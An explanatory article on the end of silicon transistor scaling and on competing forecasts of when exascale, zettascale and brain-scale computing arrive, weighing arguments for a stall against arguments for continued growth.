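# The End of Silicon Scaling and Forecasts of Exascale and Brain-Scale Computing

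## What silicon scaling, exascale and brain-scale computing mean

Silicon scaling is the improvement in computing that comes from making silicon transistors smaller. A transistor is an electrically controlled switch, and nearly all chips today use transistors made with one silicon technology, CMOS (complementary metal–oxide–semiconductor). For about four decades, smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster and used less energy, and computing power grew exponentially. Forecasters plotted that growth as a straight line on a logarithmic scale and extended the line to predict when computers would reach a distant target.

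Two of those targets are exascale and brain-scale computing. An exascale machine performs 10^18 arithmetic operations per second, a speed a supercomputer officially passed in 2022. Brain-scale computing means enough processing power to match or simulate a human brain in real time. Estimates of how much that is differ by many orders of magnitude.

Transistors cannot shrink forever. Some forecasters concluded that the end of shrinking, together with slow investment in replacements for silicon, would stall computing power through the 2020s and delay exascale and brain-scale computing. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what smaller transistors improve, which changed in the mid-2000s.

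### Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, research director at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, first presented it as a claim about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), he reasoned that adding components to a chip lowers the cost per component until manufacturing defects ruin so many chips that the cost rises again. The number of components that minimized this cost was about 50 in 1965. It had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975.

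The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *The End of Moore's Law*, counts only four real data points on the graph behind Moore's projection, for chips with 8, 16, 32 and 64 components. The projection still held for its ten years, and in 1975 Moore lengthened the doubling time to two years. Brooks also explains that fitting twice as many components on the same area requires shrinking each side of a component to about 71% of its former length, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about one half.

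In everyday use, "Moore's law" has come to refer to four different quantities: the density of transistors on a chip, the cost of each transistor, the speed at which it switches, and the energy it uses per operation. Moore wrote mainly about density and cost. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) attributes some of the confusion to the popular press, which used the term for the combined gains from denser chips, faster transistors and better processor design.

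The mix-up did little harm while all four quantities improved together, but one can improve without the others. Finer patterns need more expensive equipment, so density can rise while the cost of a transistor does not fall. Kressel's essay for the OECD, *The end of Moore's Law?*, describes unit costs starting to rise at the smallest sizes. Density can also rise while clock speed barely changes, as has happened since about 2005. People who agree on every measurement can therefore still disagree about whether Moore's law has ended.

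### Dennard scaling

Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors are faster and use proportionally less power, so power per unit of chip area stays constant. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) set it out in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*.

The derivation starts from the power that a switching transistor draws. Each switch charges a small capacitance C (the amount of charge that the transistor and its wiring take up per volt) to the supply voltage V, which uses energy proportional to C × V². At f switches per second, the power is

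P = C × V² × f

Now divide every length by a factor k, and divide the voltage by k too.

1. Each transistor covers 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the chip.
2. Capacitance is proportional to area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer. Area falls to 1/k² and thickness to 1/k, so C falls to 1/k.
3. The current I also falls to 1/k. The time to switch is proportional to C × V / I, which comes to 1/k, so the clock frequency f can rise by k.
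4. Power per transistor becomes (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k².
5. With k² times as many transistors per unit area, each drawing 1/k² of the power, power density does not change.

Dennard and colleagues tested the rule by making transistors at two sizes that differed by a factor of k = 5. The current–voltage curves of the two sizes matched once both axes were rescaled by five. The main discrepancy was that charge moved about ten percent less easily through the smaller device.

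Between chip generations, k was typically 1.4, which shrank transistor dimensions to about 71% of their previous size, as Moore's doubling requires. Each step doubled the number of transistors, let them run 1.4 times faster and cut the energy per switch by a factor of k³, or about 2.7. A chip of the same size and power could therefore do nearly three times the work.

As transistors shrink and run faster, power per unit area stays constant only if the voltage V also falls. If V stays fixed, the lower capacitance and higher frequency cancel, so each transistor draws as much power as before, but k² times as many transistors share the same area.

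| Change per generation | Voltage falls with size | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | k² | k² |
| Capacitance per transistor | 1/k | 1/k |
| Voltage squared | 1/k² | 1 |
| Clock frequency | k | k |
| Power per unit area (product of the rows above) | 1 | k² |

At k = 1.4, the fixed-voltage chip produces twice as much heat per square millimetre after one generation and nearly thirty times as much after five. No cooling system can keep up with that, so designers have to give up some of the performance gain. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) reports that only half of the new chip can run at the higher speed on the power that the whole previous chip used. Each generation then yields about 1.4 times the performance, instead of almost three times. Even if the whole chip runs at the old clock speed, power density still rises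 by a factor of k.

That is a slowdown, meaning growth at a lower rate. The loss of Dennard scaling does not by itself cause a stall, which would mean years of near-zero growth.

### Why voltage stopped falling and clocks levelled off

Leakage stopped the voltage from falling. A transistor in its "off" state blocks current with an energy barrier, whose height engineers express as a threshold voltage. At any temperature, electrons have a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier. Their number rises exponentially as the barrier gets lower. By the National Research Council's figures, leakage rises about tenfold for every 100 millivolts the threshold is lowered.

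Early thresholds were around 800 millivolts, where leakage was far too small to matter, so chipmakers could lower them for many years with almost no drawback. But by the tenfold rule, going from 800 to 300 millivolts multiplies leakage by 100,000. Leakage began to constrain designs at about the 130-nanometre process node (a node is a generation of chip manufacturing), and by the 90-nanometre node it was affecting the power of whole chips.

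Lowering the supply voltage without also lowering the threshold voltage would not have helped much. A transistor's speed depends roughly on the gap between the two, so a lower supply voltage would have made the chip slower. From that point, both voltages fell only very slowly.

Dennard and colleagues had already reported in 1974 that the current below the threshold voltage does not scale with the rest of the device, because it depends on temperature, which stays the same as the device shrinks. Cooling the chip would help in principle, but they did not pursue it for devices that have to work at room temperature. The National Research Council later judged that refrigeration's drawbacks usually outweigh its benefits, with a possible exception for very large computing centres. It added that many of the proposed replacements for CMOS also control electrons with a thermal barrier and would run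 into their own power limits.

Clock speeds were especially vulnerable because designers had already pushed them beyond what smaller transistors alone allowed, by cutting the work into shorter steps. The length of a clock cycle fell from 60–90 basic gate delays at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 by 2003–2004. This took a lot of power. After adjusting for differences in manufacturing technology, Intel's Pentium 4 processor was about 6 times faster than its older i486 but drew 23 times the power. Chips were approaching 130 watts, roughly the most that air cooling can remove, just as the voltage stopped falling.

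Single-processor performance grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years before its growth slowed substantially. The Simons Foundation's *A Reckoning for Moore's Law* dates the plateau in clock speed to 2005. The Next Platform (2019) reported that processors rarely ran much above 3.5 gigahertz, with 5 gigahertz close to the maximum.

Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A higher clock speed makes almost any calculation faster, but extra cores help only to the extent that the work can be split into parts that run at the same time. Accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs), are chips specialised for parallel arithmetic, which makes them faster at that work but less useful for other calculations.

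### FLOP/s, precision and Linpack

Forecasts of exascale and brain-scale computing usually express computer speed in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation adds or multiplies two numbers stored in a binary form of scientific notation.

The same chip can have several FLOP/s ratings, depending on how many bits it uses for each number, so a rating is of little use unless this precision is stated. Scientific supercomputers conventionally use double precision, which is 64 bits, or about 16 significant decimal digits. AI chips mostly use 16, 8 or 4 bits, because neural networks tolerate rough arithmetic and shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less energy.

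Linpack is the usual measure of supercomputer speed. It is the benchmark behind the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest machines published twice a year since 1993. The computer solves a dense system of n linear equations, which takes about (2/3) × n³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the running time. Operators choose the n that best suits their machine. Ten million equations, for instance, need about 6.7 × 10^20 operations, or 11 minutes at exascale speed. The rules in TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* require full 64-bit arithmetic. They forbid solving the system at lower precision and then refining the answer, as well as imitating floating-point arithmetic with integers.

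Exascale in the strict sense is 10^18 double-precision FLOP/s on Linpack, and zettascale is 10^21. Looser definitions can give earlier dates. On a benchmark that allows lower precision, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku reached exascale in 2020, two years before the official date, with a score of 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It scored only 0.44 × 10^18 on Linpack.

Linpack is an easy test because its regular structure lets a machine run near its peak speed. LineShine, the Chinese system ranked first on the November 2026 TOP500 list, reached 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack. On HPCG, a benchmark that tests memory and communication much more heavily, it reached 22 × 10^15 FLOP/s, one percent of its Linpack score (TOP500, 2026).

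### The arithmetic of extrapolation

To date a target, a forecaster needs the present performance, the target and a yearly growth factor g. After t years the performance is start × g^t. Setting that equal to the target and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(target / start) / ln(g)

Going from exascale to zettascale is a thousandfold rise in performance. The years it takes equal ln(1,000), about 6.9, divided by ln(g), where g is the yearly growth factor. If performance grows 1.87 times a year, ln(g) is 0.626 and the rise takes 11 years. At 1.4 times a year, ln(g) is 0.336 and it takes about 20. The slower rate is practically Moore's law, since doubling every two years is growth of 1.41 times a year.

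Supercomputers long improved faster than that. According to TOP500 (2018), the fastest machine went from 59.7 × 10^9 FLOP/s in 1993 to 122 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 2018, a factor of two million in 25 years, or 1.79 per year. In *TOP500 Meanderings*, Feldman (2017) explains that buyers not only got better chips but also put more of them into each machine.

The average spans a slowdown around 2008. eWeek (2014) reported that the performance of the machine in 500th place grew by 90% a year between 1994 and 2008, and by about 55% a year over the five years before the article. A thousandfold rise takes about 11 years at the earlier rate and about 16 at the later one. At a 2019 conference covered by The Next Platform, Erich Strohmaier, one of the TOP500 list's compilers, attributed the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling.

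The time needed to reach a target is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the annual growth factor, so a stall delays the forecast date far more than a slowdown does. At 5% growth a year, a thousandfold rise takes about 140 years.

Slower growth also increases the delay caused by underestimating the target. If the true target is ten times higher than the forecaster assumed, the date slips by ln(10) / ln(g), which is 3.7 years at growth of 1.87 times a year and 6.8 years at 1.4. This hardly matters for exascale, whose target is a defined number, but it matters a lot for brain-scale computing. If two estimates of the brain's requirements differ by a factor of a million, the dates they imply are 22 years apart at the faster rate and 41 at the slower.

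## The case that computing power will stall

The case for a stall is a chain of five claims:

1. Silicon transistors stop shrinking around the mid-2020s.
2. Power no longer falls in proportion to transistor size, so larger machines run into a limit on the electricity they can use.
3. No other computing substrate (the physical material and device that does the computing) is ready to replace silicon, because investment in alternatives has been slow.
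4. Computing power therefore levels off for years.
5. Exascale and brain-scale computing therefore arrive later than straight-line forecasts predicted.

The argument for a stall is strongest when it rests on lead times. Shalf (2020), in *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law*, estimates that a new kind of transistor takes about ten years to get from a laboratory demonstration to commercial production. If transistors stop shrinking in 2025, a successor had to work in the laboratory by 2015 to be ready in time. In 2020, Shalf still knew of none that clearly did. On this reasoning, later spending can shorten the delay before a successor arrives but cannot prevent it.

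Few people believed all five claims. Some expected exascale computing to arrive late but did not expect a stall. Others expected transistors to stop shrinking but thought computers would keep improving by other means.

### Simon: exascale will be late

Simon (2007) listed seven obstacles to exascale. The first was funding, because no research programme supported production machines beyond the petaflop/s range (10^15 FLOP/s). By 2011 electricity had become a common worry. Kogge (2011) told a Caltech audience that anyone who wanted an exaflop machine should be overjoyed if it took only a million cores and one nuclear power plant.

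In May 2013 Horst Simon, deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and an editor of the TOP500 list, gave two talks on why exascale would not arrive by 2020. He explained his reasons in an interview, Bashor's *Horst Simon* (2014), where he called "straight line" extrapolation wrong. In 1992 a forecaster had a good chance of predicting when the first teraflop/s machine (10^12 FLOP/s) would arrive, because Moore's law and growing parallelism both continued. But in 2013 nobody knew which type of processor would lead to exascale, and power had become the main constraint on design.

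By Simon's figures, the most efficient system needed one to two megawatts per petaflop/s. An exascale machine would then draw 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts, compared with 20 to 30 in the most optimistic predictions for 2020, so efficiency had to improve by a factor of 33 to 100. His estimate fits Japan's K computer, which drew 12 to 13 megawatts for about 10 petaflop/s, but it was on the high side. At the efficiency of IBM's Sequoia, an exascale machine would have needed about 400 megawatts, which is still 13 to 20 times the predicted power.

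Simon doubted that efficiency would keep rising fast enough to close the gap. The recent gains came from a switch, around 2010, to accelerators and to chips with many simple cores, which save energy by using less of it to organise the work and more for arithmetic. Simon called this a one-time gain that would not continue without other new technology.

He also expected moving data to take more energy than calculating with it, even within a chip. The energy needed to send a bit along a wire is proportional to C × V², as it is for a transistor, but a wire's capacitance depends mostly on its length, so making the wire thinner saves little. Shalf later said that moving two operands just 2 millimetres across a chip takes more energy than the floating-point operation on them. This limits what better arithmetic circuits can achieve. If data movement takes 60% of a machine's energy, for example, arithmetic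 that used no energy would raise efficiency by only two thirds.

Simon concluded from this that exascale would be late. He bet Thomas Lippert, head of the Jülich supercomputing centre, $2,000 (or €2,000) that no machine would pass one exaflop/s on Linpack by November 2019, and he won. He also estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take 1 to 10 exaflop/s and 4 petabytes of memory, so a delay to exascale would delay brain-scale computing too.

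Simon did not predict a stall. A year later, his *Usable Exascale and Beyond Moore's Law* (2014) described growth as "slowing measurably" over the previous five years and discussed how to reach exascale within the next decade. Others retold his prediction in stronger terms. On the technology forum Slashdot, anzha's *Has Supercomputing Hit a Brick Wall?* summarised Simon's view as supercomputing "hitting a wall".

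The power limit was also partly financial. In The Register's *Power-mad HPC fans told* (2013), Simon and Jack Dongarra, another TOP500 editor, discussed power as the biggest challenge. In an interview for the supercomputing conference SC16 (2015), Dongarra said engineers could already build an exascale machine, but it would be too expensive. He expected the United States to reach exascale in 2022, when the money would be in place.

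### Sterling: zettascale will never come

Thomas Sterling, a pioneer of building supercomputers from clusters of ordinary computers, predicted a stall. In Hemsoth's interview *Thomas Sterling* (2012), he said that computers would never reach zettascale, "at least not by doing discrete floating point operations". He expected the performance of any single program to level off as transistors approached atomic size, and guessed that the limit would be about 64 exaflop/s.

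Sterling accepted that computing power would level off, but his ceiling applies to only one way of computing. He expected somebody eventually to devise an alternative to silicon, perhaps something akin to quantum or biological computing.

A week later, the industry analyst Barr (2012) replied in *Zettaflops Will Happen Says HPC Analyst* that he could not refute any of Sterling's facts but was certain the conclusion was wrong. Straight-line graphs pointed to zettascale around 2030. Barr's main evidence was that the many earlier claims about the limits of chipmaking had all been wrong. This is a weak argument against a physical limit, since each new generation of transistors brings the limit closer.

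Neither forecast looks safe. The fastest machine of November 2026 reached 2.2 exaflop/s on Linpack. The record would have to grow more than fourfold every year until 2030 to meet Barr's date. But Sterling's ceiling is still 29 times higher than the record, which would reach it only around 2036 at Moore's-law growth.

### Shalf and the advisory committee: shrinking will end

In a 2019 interview with Berkeley Lab, John Shalf, who leads the lab's computer science department, said that Dennard scaling had ended and that transistors would next stop shrinking altogether. He said exascale would be the last step of Moore's law "before the bottom drops out".

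In his 2020 article, he expected Moore's law to flatten by 2025. He relied on the chip industry's forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. In its last edition, the industry predicted that transistors would stop shrinking in 2021. In the 2013 edition, it had expected this to happen a decade later.

The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC), which advises the US Department of Energy, expected Moore's law to run out later, by 2033. ASCAC's *Future High Performance Computing Capabilities* (2019) gave that date and called the 2020s "post-exascale" and the 2030s and beyond "post-Moore". The draft, ASCAC's *Future High Performance Computing Capabilities* (2017), used the same periods and end date. The committee's source was the 2017 edition of a successor roadmap, which the engineering association IEEE had taken over after the chip industry withdrew its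 sponsorship.

The committee argued that a "1.0-nanometre" transistor in 2033 would be only five silicon atoms across, but it was treating the name of a process node as a length. The roadmap table in the same report gives a physical gate length of 10 nanometres for 2033, or about fifty atoms by the committee's figure for atomic size.

The table also shows why Shalf's date of 2025 and the committee's date of 2033 are closer than they look. Gate length falls from 20 nanometres in 2017 to 10 in 2027 and then stays there. After that, much of the projected gain in density comes from stacking circuits in layers. Shalf's date is about two years before gates stop shrinking in the roadmap, and the committee's is when the other ways to add transistors run out.

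Shalf and a colleague had surveyed possible successors to silicon for the White House science office in 2013. They found many candidates, but no obvious replacement that anyone had demonstrated in a laboratory. Shalf concluded that the search was "already a decade too late". He did not count quantum or brain-inspired computers as replacements, because they mainly help with problems that digital computers handle badly.

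The committee's evidence on investment is too narrow to support the argument that computing power will stall. The committee warned that the Department of Energy had lost momentum in funding applied mathematics and computer science, and that the push to deliver an exascale machine on time had held back work on new kinds of computing. These warnings concern one department, and mostly its research on methods and software. The committee's report also lists other agencies and companies that were investing in new hardware.

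Neither Shalf nor the committee forecast a stall. Shalf called the gain from GPUs "a one-time jump" that offered no new exponential path, but he expected specialised chips and better packaging to keep improving performance in the coming decade. This was partly because, as the economists Thompson and Spanuth had argued, specialised chips become worth their cost when general-purpose chips improve more slowly. One of his examples, the Anton machine, ran molecular simulations nearly 180 times faster than general supercomputers of its time. His closing pages left open whether the semiconductor roadmap had 10 or 20 years left, which is hard to reconcile with a flattening by 2025.

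### The same worry applied to AI

The essay *Slowing Moore's Law*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, starts from brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer. Emulation needs enormous computing power, so it depends on further progress in chips, which requires ever more expensive factories. Gwern's main conclusion is that governments could delay emulation by regulating those factories.

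The essay also describes how a stall could happen without regulation. The cost of a leading factory rose from about $1.5 billion in 1998 to $5 billion in 2010, and Gwern thought it might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. At some point nobody would build the next one because it would be a bad investment. But in a 2003 article that the essay quotes, the journalist Philip Ross points out that a $100 billion factory would still be profitable if it made transistors cheaply enough to undercut its rivals. A stall for economic reasons therefore also requires the cost per transistor to stop falling, or demand to run out.

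In *The Transistor Cliff* (2023), Constantin considered how the end of transistor shrinking would affect AI, and gave two physical reasons to expect it within a decade. Below a gate length of about 4 to 5 nanometres, random heat motion can switch a transistor on and off, and she expected chipmakers to reach that size by 2030. She also expected printing circuits with light to reach its limit around 2029. In her pessimistic scenario, the speed of AI chips rises a hundredfold by 2030, then stays flat for a decade. In another scenario, which she called "moderately likely", stacked chips keep Moore's law going until 2040.

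Constantin thought memory might be a tighter limit than transistors. Over 20 years, the speed at which processors can read from memory had grown 30-fold, while their arithmetic speed had grown 90,000-fold. She calculated that if developers refuse to let training runs get much longer, the computing power they can use will grow only 3-fold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. She described that world as "getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released a model with that name in 2025, although the name is little evidence of the computing power behind it. Growing 17-fold in 17 years would still be a slowdown, to about 18% a year.

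Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* forecasts that GPU performance will plateau around 2033 at 10^14 to 10^15 single-precision (32-bit) FLOP/s per GPU. The research group fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all of the progress. It then assumed that transistors cannot shrink below about the size of an atom and that each core needs a minimum number of transistors. In the model, GPUs reach the size limit around 2030 and the core limit around 2033.

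The forecast levels off because the model includes no other source of improvement. Epoch AI left out stacked chips, new computing substrates and tensor cores, the circuits that AI chips use for low-precision matrix arithmetic. The result is a fair estimate of when one source of improvement will run out, but it cannot show that performance will stop rising.

Together AI's *Research POV* (December 2025) responded to new claims that stalled GPU progress would hold back AI. It argued that developers use only a fraction of what existing chips can do.

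### Where a slowdown turns into a stall

| Holder | Shrinking ends | Power limits machines | No successor ready | Computing power stalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterling, 2012 | Near atomic size | Yes | Expected one eventually | Yes, near 64 exaflop/s |
| Simon, 2013 | Not argued | Yes | Partly | No, exascale is late |
| ASCAC, 2019 | By 2033 | Limits clock speed | Research underfunded | No |
| Shalf, 2020 | By 2025 | Yes, through data movement | Yes | No, if chips specialise |
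| Gwern | May become unprofitable | Not argued | Not argued | Possible |
| Constantin, 2023 | About 2029–2030 | Memory is the tighter limit | Alternatives unproven | In one scenario |
| Epoch AI | About 2030 | Not modelled | Not modelled | Yes, within its model |

Simon and Shalf, who had the most detailed evidence about electrical power and shrinking transistors, did not conclude that computing power would level off. To infer a stall from their evidence, one must also assume that only smaller transistors or a new substrate can keep raising performance. The argument for a stall depends most on this assumption but leaves it unstated, and Shalf explicitly rejected it for the 2020s.

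A machine's performance is its efficiency, in FLOP/s per watt, multiplied by the power it draws, so performance will stall only if both stop growing. If efficiency improves by only 10% a year and the power supply stays fixed, a thousandfold rise in performance takes about 72 years. If owners also expand the power supply by 20% a year, performance grows by 32% a year and the same rise takes 25 years.

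Efficiency gains would probably taper off rather than stop all at once. In the roadmap the committee used, supply voltage falls from 0.75 volts in 2017 to 0.40 volts in 2033. Since switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, that alone would make each switch about 3.5 times more efficient, a gain of about 8% a year, which is far slower than under Dennard scaling.

Even if accelerators are a one-time gain, several such gains in a row can look like steady growth, so anyone predicting a stall has to show that no more are coming. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) gives some support for caution. It describes specialisation as a way to keep improving "at least temporarily", and finds that newer GPUs generally perform better but use more energy and have higher prices. Growth of that kind can continue only as long as buyers are willing to pay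 more.

The dates are also a problem for the chain, because exascale arrived in 2022, before the supposed end of shrinking. The end of shrinking therefore cannot explain why exascale was late, though Simon's power argument can. A stall from 2025 onwards would affect progress towards zettascale and towards the higher estimates of what a brain requires. The fastest machines are already within Simon's own estimate of 1 to 10 exaflop/s, at least in arithmetic speed.

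### What would confirm or refute each claim

Whether computing power seems to be stalling can depend on the measure, so a fair test has to fix the measure in advance. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that, at the rates of the time, GPU arithmetic would become ten times cheaper in about 17 years for 32-bit operations, 10 years for 16-bit operations, and 5 years for 16-bit operations that multiply and add in one step. Those rates equal yearly improvements of about 14%, 26% and 58%, respectively.

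In a presentation on trends in 64-bit arithmetic, Larry Kaplan expected performance to rise faster at lower precision than at 64 bits. He extrapolated the current trend to reach an "effective" zettaflop/s by 2032 on a benchmark that allows lower precision. Double-precision (64-bit) computing could stall while AI computing keeps growing.

Tests of shrinking should likewise use measured lengths rather than node names. One such length is the pitch, which *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* describes as a measure of how closely engineers can pack parallel lines on a chip.

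| Claim | Would confirm it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking ends in the mid-2020s | Gate and wire pitch stay the same over two or more new nodes | Pitch keeps falling into the 2030s |
| Power limits larger machines | FLOP/s per watt levels off and owners stop adding power | Efficiency keeps rising, or owners keep building machines that draw more power |
| No successor is ready because investment is slow | No non-silicon processor reaches volume production by 2035, and research budgets stay small | A general-purpose non-silicon processor goes on sale, or large budgets still fail to produce one |
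| Computing power stalls | At a fixed precision, the fastest machines improve by less than about 5% a year for five years | Growth stays well above that after shrinking has ended |
| Forecast dates slip because of a stall | Zettascale misses 2033, the date implied by the pre-2008 growth rate, after years of near-zero growth | Zettascale arrives by then, or arrives late after steady but slower growth |

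## The case that computing power will keep growing

People who expect computing power to keep growing give three reasons. Some expect a new technology to replace silicon. Others think silicon can keep improving for a long time. Even if both groups are wrong, buyers can add more chips, or more specialised ones. These arguments can fail independently. The new technology may arrive late, heat may prevent chips from using the improvements still possible in silicon, and the money or electricity for more chips may run out.

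### Succession

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil regards Moore's law as the latest part of a much longer trend. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing on a logarithmic scale how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The machines span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

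Measuring by price lets one curve cover all five technologies, since a relay has no transistors to count. Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve (slow growth, then fast growth, then levelling off), and that the next takes over as the old one reaches its limit. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he gives the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers shrank until they could no longer keep the vacuum. Transistors, which work differently, then replaced them. Moore's law could therefore end, as Kurzweil expected it would by 2019, without ending the trend.

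The points bend upwards even on a logarithmic scale. By Kurzweil's figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He fitted this formula:

Calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) / 100) − 11)

Kurzweil's formula for the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys gives 0.00001 for 1900, about 2.5 billion for 2000 and about 10^16 for 2023, roughly when he expected $1,000 to buy the processing power of a human brain.

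Kurzweil attributes the curve to feedback. In his model, V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and W is the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, so both W and V grow exponentially. If spending on computing also rises exponentially, knowledge accumulates even faster, and the exponential growth rate itself increases.

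Kurzweil's own later figures suggest that this acceleration has stopped. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 11,200-fold since 2005, doubling about every 16 months. The 2001 formula gives about 220,000-fold for 2005 to 2023, so the real gain was about one-twentieth of that. Computing power per dollar still grew by about 68% a year.

Kurzweil's choice of points makes the succession of technologies look more dependable than it was. Each point is the best value for money of its day, as the investor Steve Jurvetson notes in his updated version of the chart, *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009). This is a fair measure of what the best-informed buyer could get, but it omits technologies that engineers worked on for years and that never took the lead. In an abstract on Moore's law, Ilkka Tuomi complains that extensions of the law had smoothed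 away kinks in the history, and adds that true innovation "is not predictable".

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*, Adam Becker argues that nothing guarantees a new technology will be ready in time to continue the trend. He compares computing with the top speed of human travel, which rose exponentially as trains, cars, aeroplanes and rockets succeeded the horse. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour, and nobody had gone faster by the time Becker wrote. The comparison shows that such a series of replacements can end, but not that computing's will, and four past transitions are too few to settle the question either way.

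Kurzweil's forecasts of the sixth technology are a better test, and their timing was wrong. In 2001 he thought it obvious that three-dimensional circuits would come next, perhaps using carbon nanotubes. A year or two later, he wrote that three-dimensional molecular computing would arrive "in plenty of time before Moore's Law runs out". Kurzweil (2007) expected a nanotube circuit on the market within a year. As Becker points out, nanotubes have not taken over. Chipmakers now stack silicon circuits in layers, which was also on Kurzweil's list, but this extends the old technology rather than replacing it.

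Becker also cites economists at Stanford and MIT who found that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, an increase of about 7% a year. This contradicts Kurzweil's simpler model, in which each addition to knowledge stays equally productive. Growing budgets can offset the decline in productivity, as his fuller model allows, but the trend then depends on budgets continuing to grow.

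The evidence for continued growth also depends on the measure. Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, show that a clock-speed projection in Kurzweil's 2005 book failed and that memory prices were falling more slowly than before. But computations per dollar had kept rising exponentially after clock speeds levelled off. So the succession argument has held up best for computations per dollar, the measure Kurzweil stressed most, and it gives less support to forecasts that need fast clocks or cheap memory.

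### Room left in silicon

Veedrac, a pseudonymous writer, argued in 2021 that silicon could still improve a great deal. Veedrac starts from the record of transistor density, which had grown exponentially at a steady rate for 50 years despite repeated warnings that the end was near. Veedrac treats this record only as a reason to expect continued growth by default, and accepts that Moore's law will end, perhaps suddenly.

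The industry roadmap implied about a billion transistors per square millimetre by 2028, some 20 times the density of Nvidia's GPUs at the time. After that, chipmakers can stack circuits in layers. A block of silicon 30 millimetres square and 4 millimetres high has room for 100 layers, which would hold about 100 trillion transistors. Intel was already selling flash memory with 144 layers. Even in that block, there would be about two billion atoms per transistor, so physics would allow much smaller transistors.

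Heat is the weak point of the stacked design. Veedrac left energy efficiency out of the essay and later regretted it. One version of Nvidia's A100, a chip with roughly the same area as that block, drew 250 watts. A hundred such layers would produce 25 kilowatts of heat in a space the size of a large postage stamp. Veedrac proposed running coolant through channels inside the stack. That might carry the heat away, but the owner would still have to supply the electricity.

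One critic of the essay thought power was already the main constraint on GPU design. The critic put the chance of a tenfold gain in operations per joule by 2028 at about 65%, and the chance of a hundredfold gain at about 10%. Better transistors would provide only about a factor of two of the tenfold gain, and circuits for low-precision arithmetic would provide the rest. Veedrac thought a tenfold gain from transistors alone was too optimistic.

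Stacking suits memory better than logic, because a computer uses only a small part of its memory at any moment. Veedrac considered memory a more likely short-term obstacle than transistor density, because the price of DRAM, the usual working memory, had stagnated since about 2010. There were many possible replacements, but Veedrac expected most of them to fail. DRAM is hard to stack because, unlike flash, it keeps almost every part powered all the time, according to *Scenario Magazine*'s *The End of Moore's Law*.

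The chip designer Jim Keller, then a senior vice president at Intel, gave a different reason for optimism in a 2019 talk at Berkeley, which insideHPC's *Moore’s Law is Not Dead* (2019) summarises. He argued that exponential growth comes from many separate innovations in manufacturing, circuit design, processor design and software. Each innovation yields smaller gains as engineers exploit it, but they do not all level off at once, and new ones keep starting.

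Keller has also described asking a team for a roadmap to a 100-fold shrink. Two weeks later, the team reported a path to 50-fold. If that means 50 times as many transistors in the same space, it is 5.6 doublings, or about 11 years at the pace of Moore's law. Keller expected shrinking to continue for another 10 to 20 years.

Keller concedes more than the title of the talk suggests. He said he was "not pedantic" about transistors shrinking, and according to the news report on MacSurfer, his case rested partly on redefining Moore's law. He also listed transistor performance and power among the variables with diminishing returns. Simon's argument about exascale depended on power, so Keller does not really answer it.

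Others in the industry expect similarly mixed progress. In 2020, Data Center Knowledge quoted Shekhar Borkar of the chip designer Qualcomm, who did not think Moore's law would end soon but wanted new devices to replace CMOS within 10 to 20 years. Simon Segars, then head of the chip designer Arm, looked to stacking and packaging for further gains. Tsu-Jae King Liu, who co-invented the FinFET transistor and sits on Intel's board, told Becker that the number of transistors per chip would keep rising exponentially through the end of the decade. But she said that the cost per transistor had risen in recent generations, and that sideways shrinking would slow or even stop.

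Becker replies that stacking cannot last either, because once transistors stop shrinking, exponential growth in their number requires exponential growth in height. He is right, but going from one layer to Veedrac's 100 could still sustain Moore's law for about 13 years, if manufacturers could afford it and cool the chips. Becker also says that silicon transistors will never get appreciably smaller because the smallest yet made are about 0.3 nanometres across. This is less convincing, because those in mass production are much larger. The roadmap that the US advisory committee used put gate length at 10 nanometres in 2027.

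Nearly all of these people had a commercial interest in what they said. Intel's 10-nanometre node was late when Keller spoke, and its rival TSMC was already shipping an equivalent. Keller now runs Tenstorrent, a company that sells AI hardware and republished the talk as *Moore's Law is Not Dead w/ Jim Keller* (2021). Pessimism can also serve a commercial interest. Jensen Huang, who has talked about Moore's law failing, heads Nvidia, whose accelerators look more attractive if ordinary processors stop improving. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to dated, measurable targets than to general assurances.

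### Scale without shrinking

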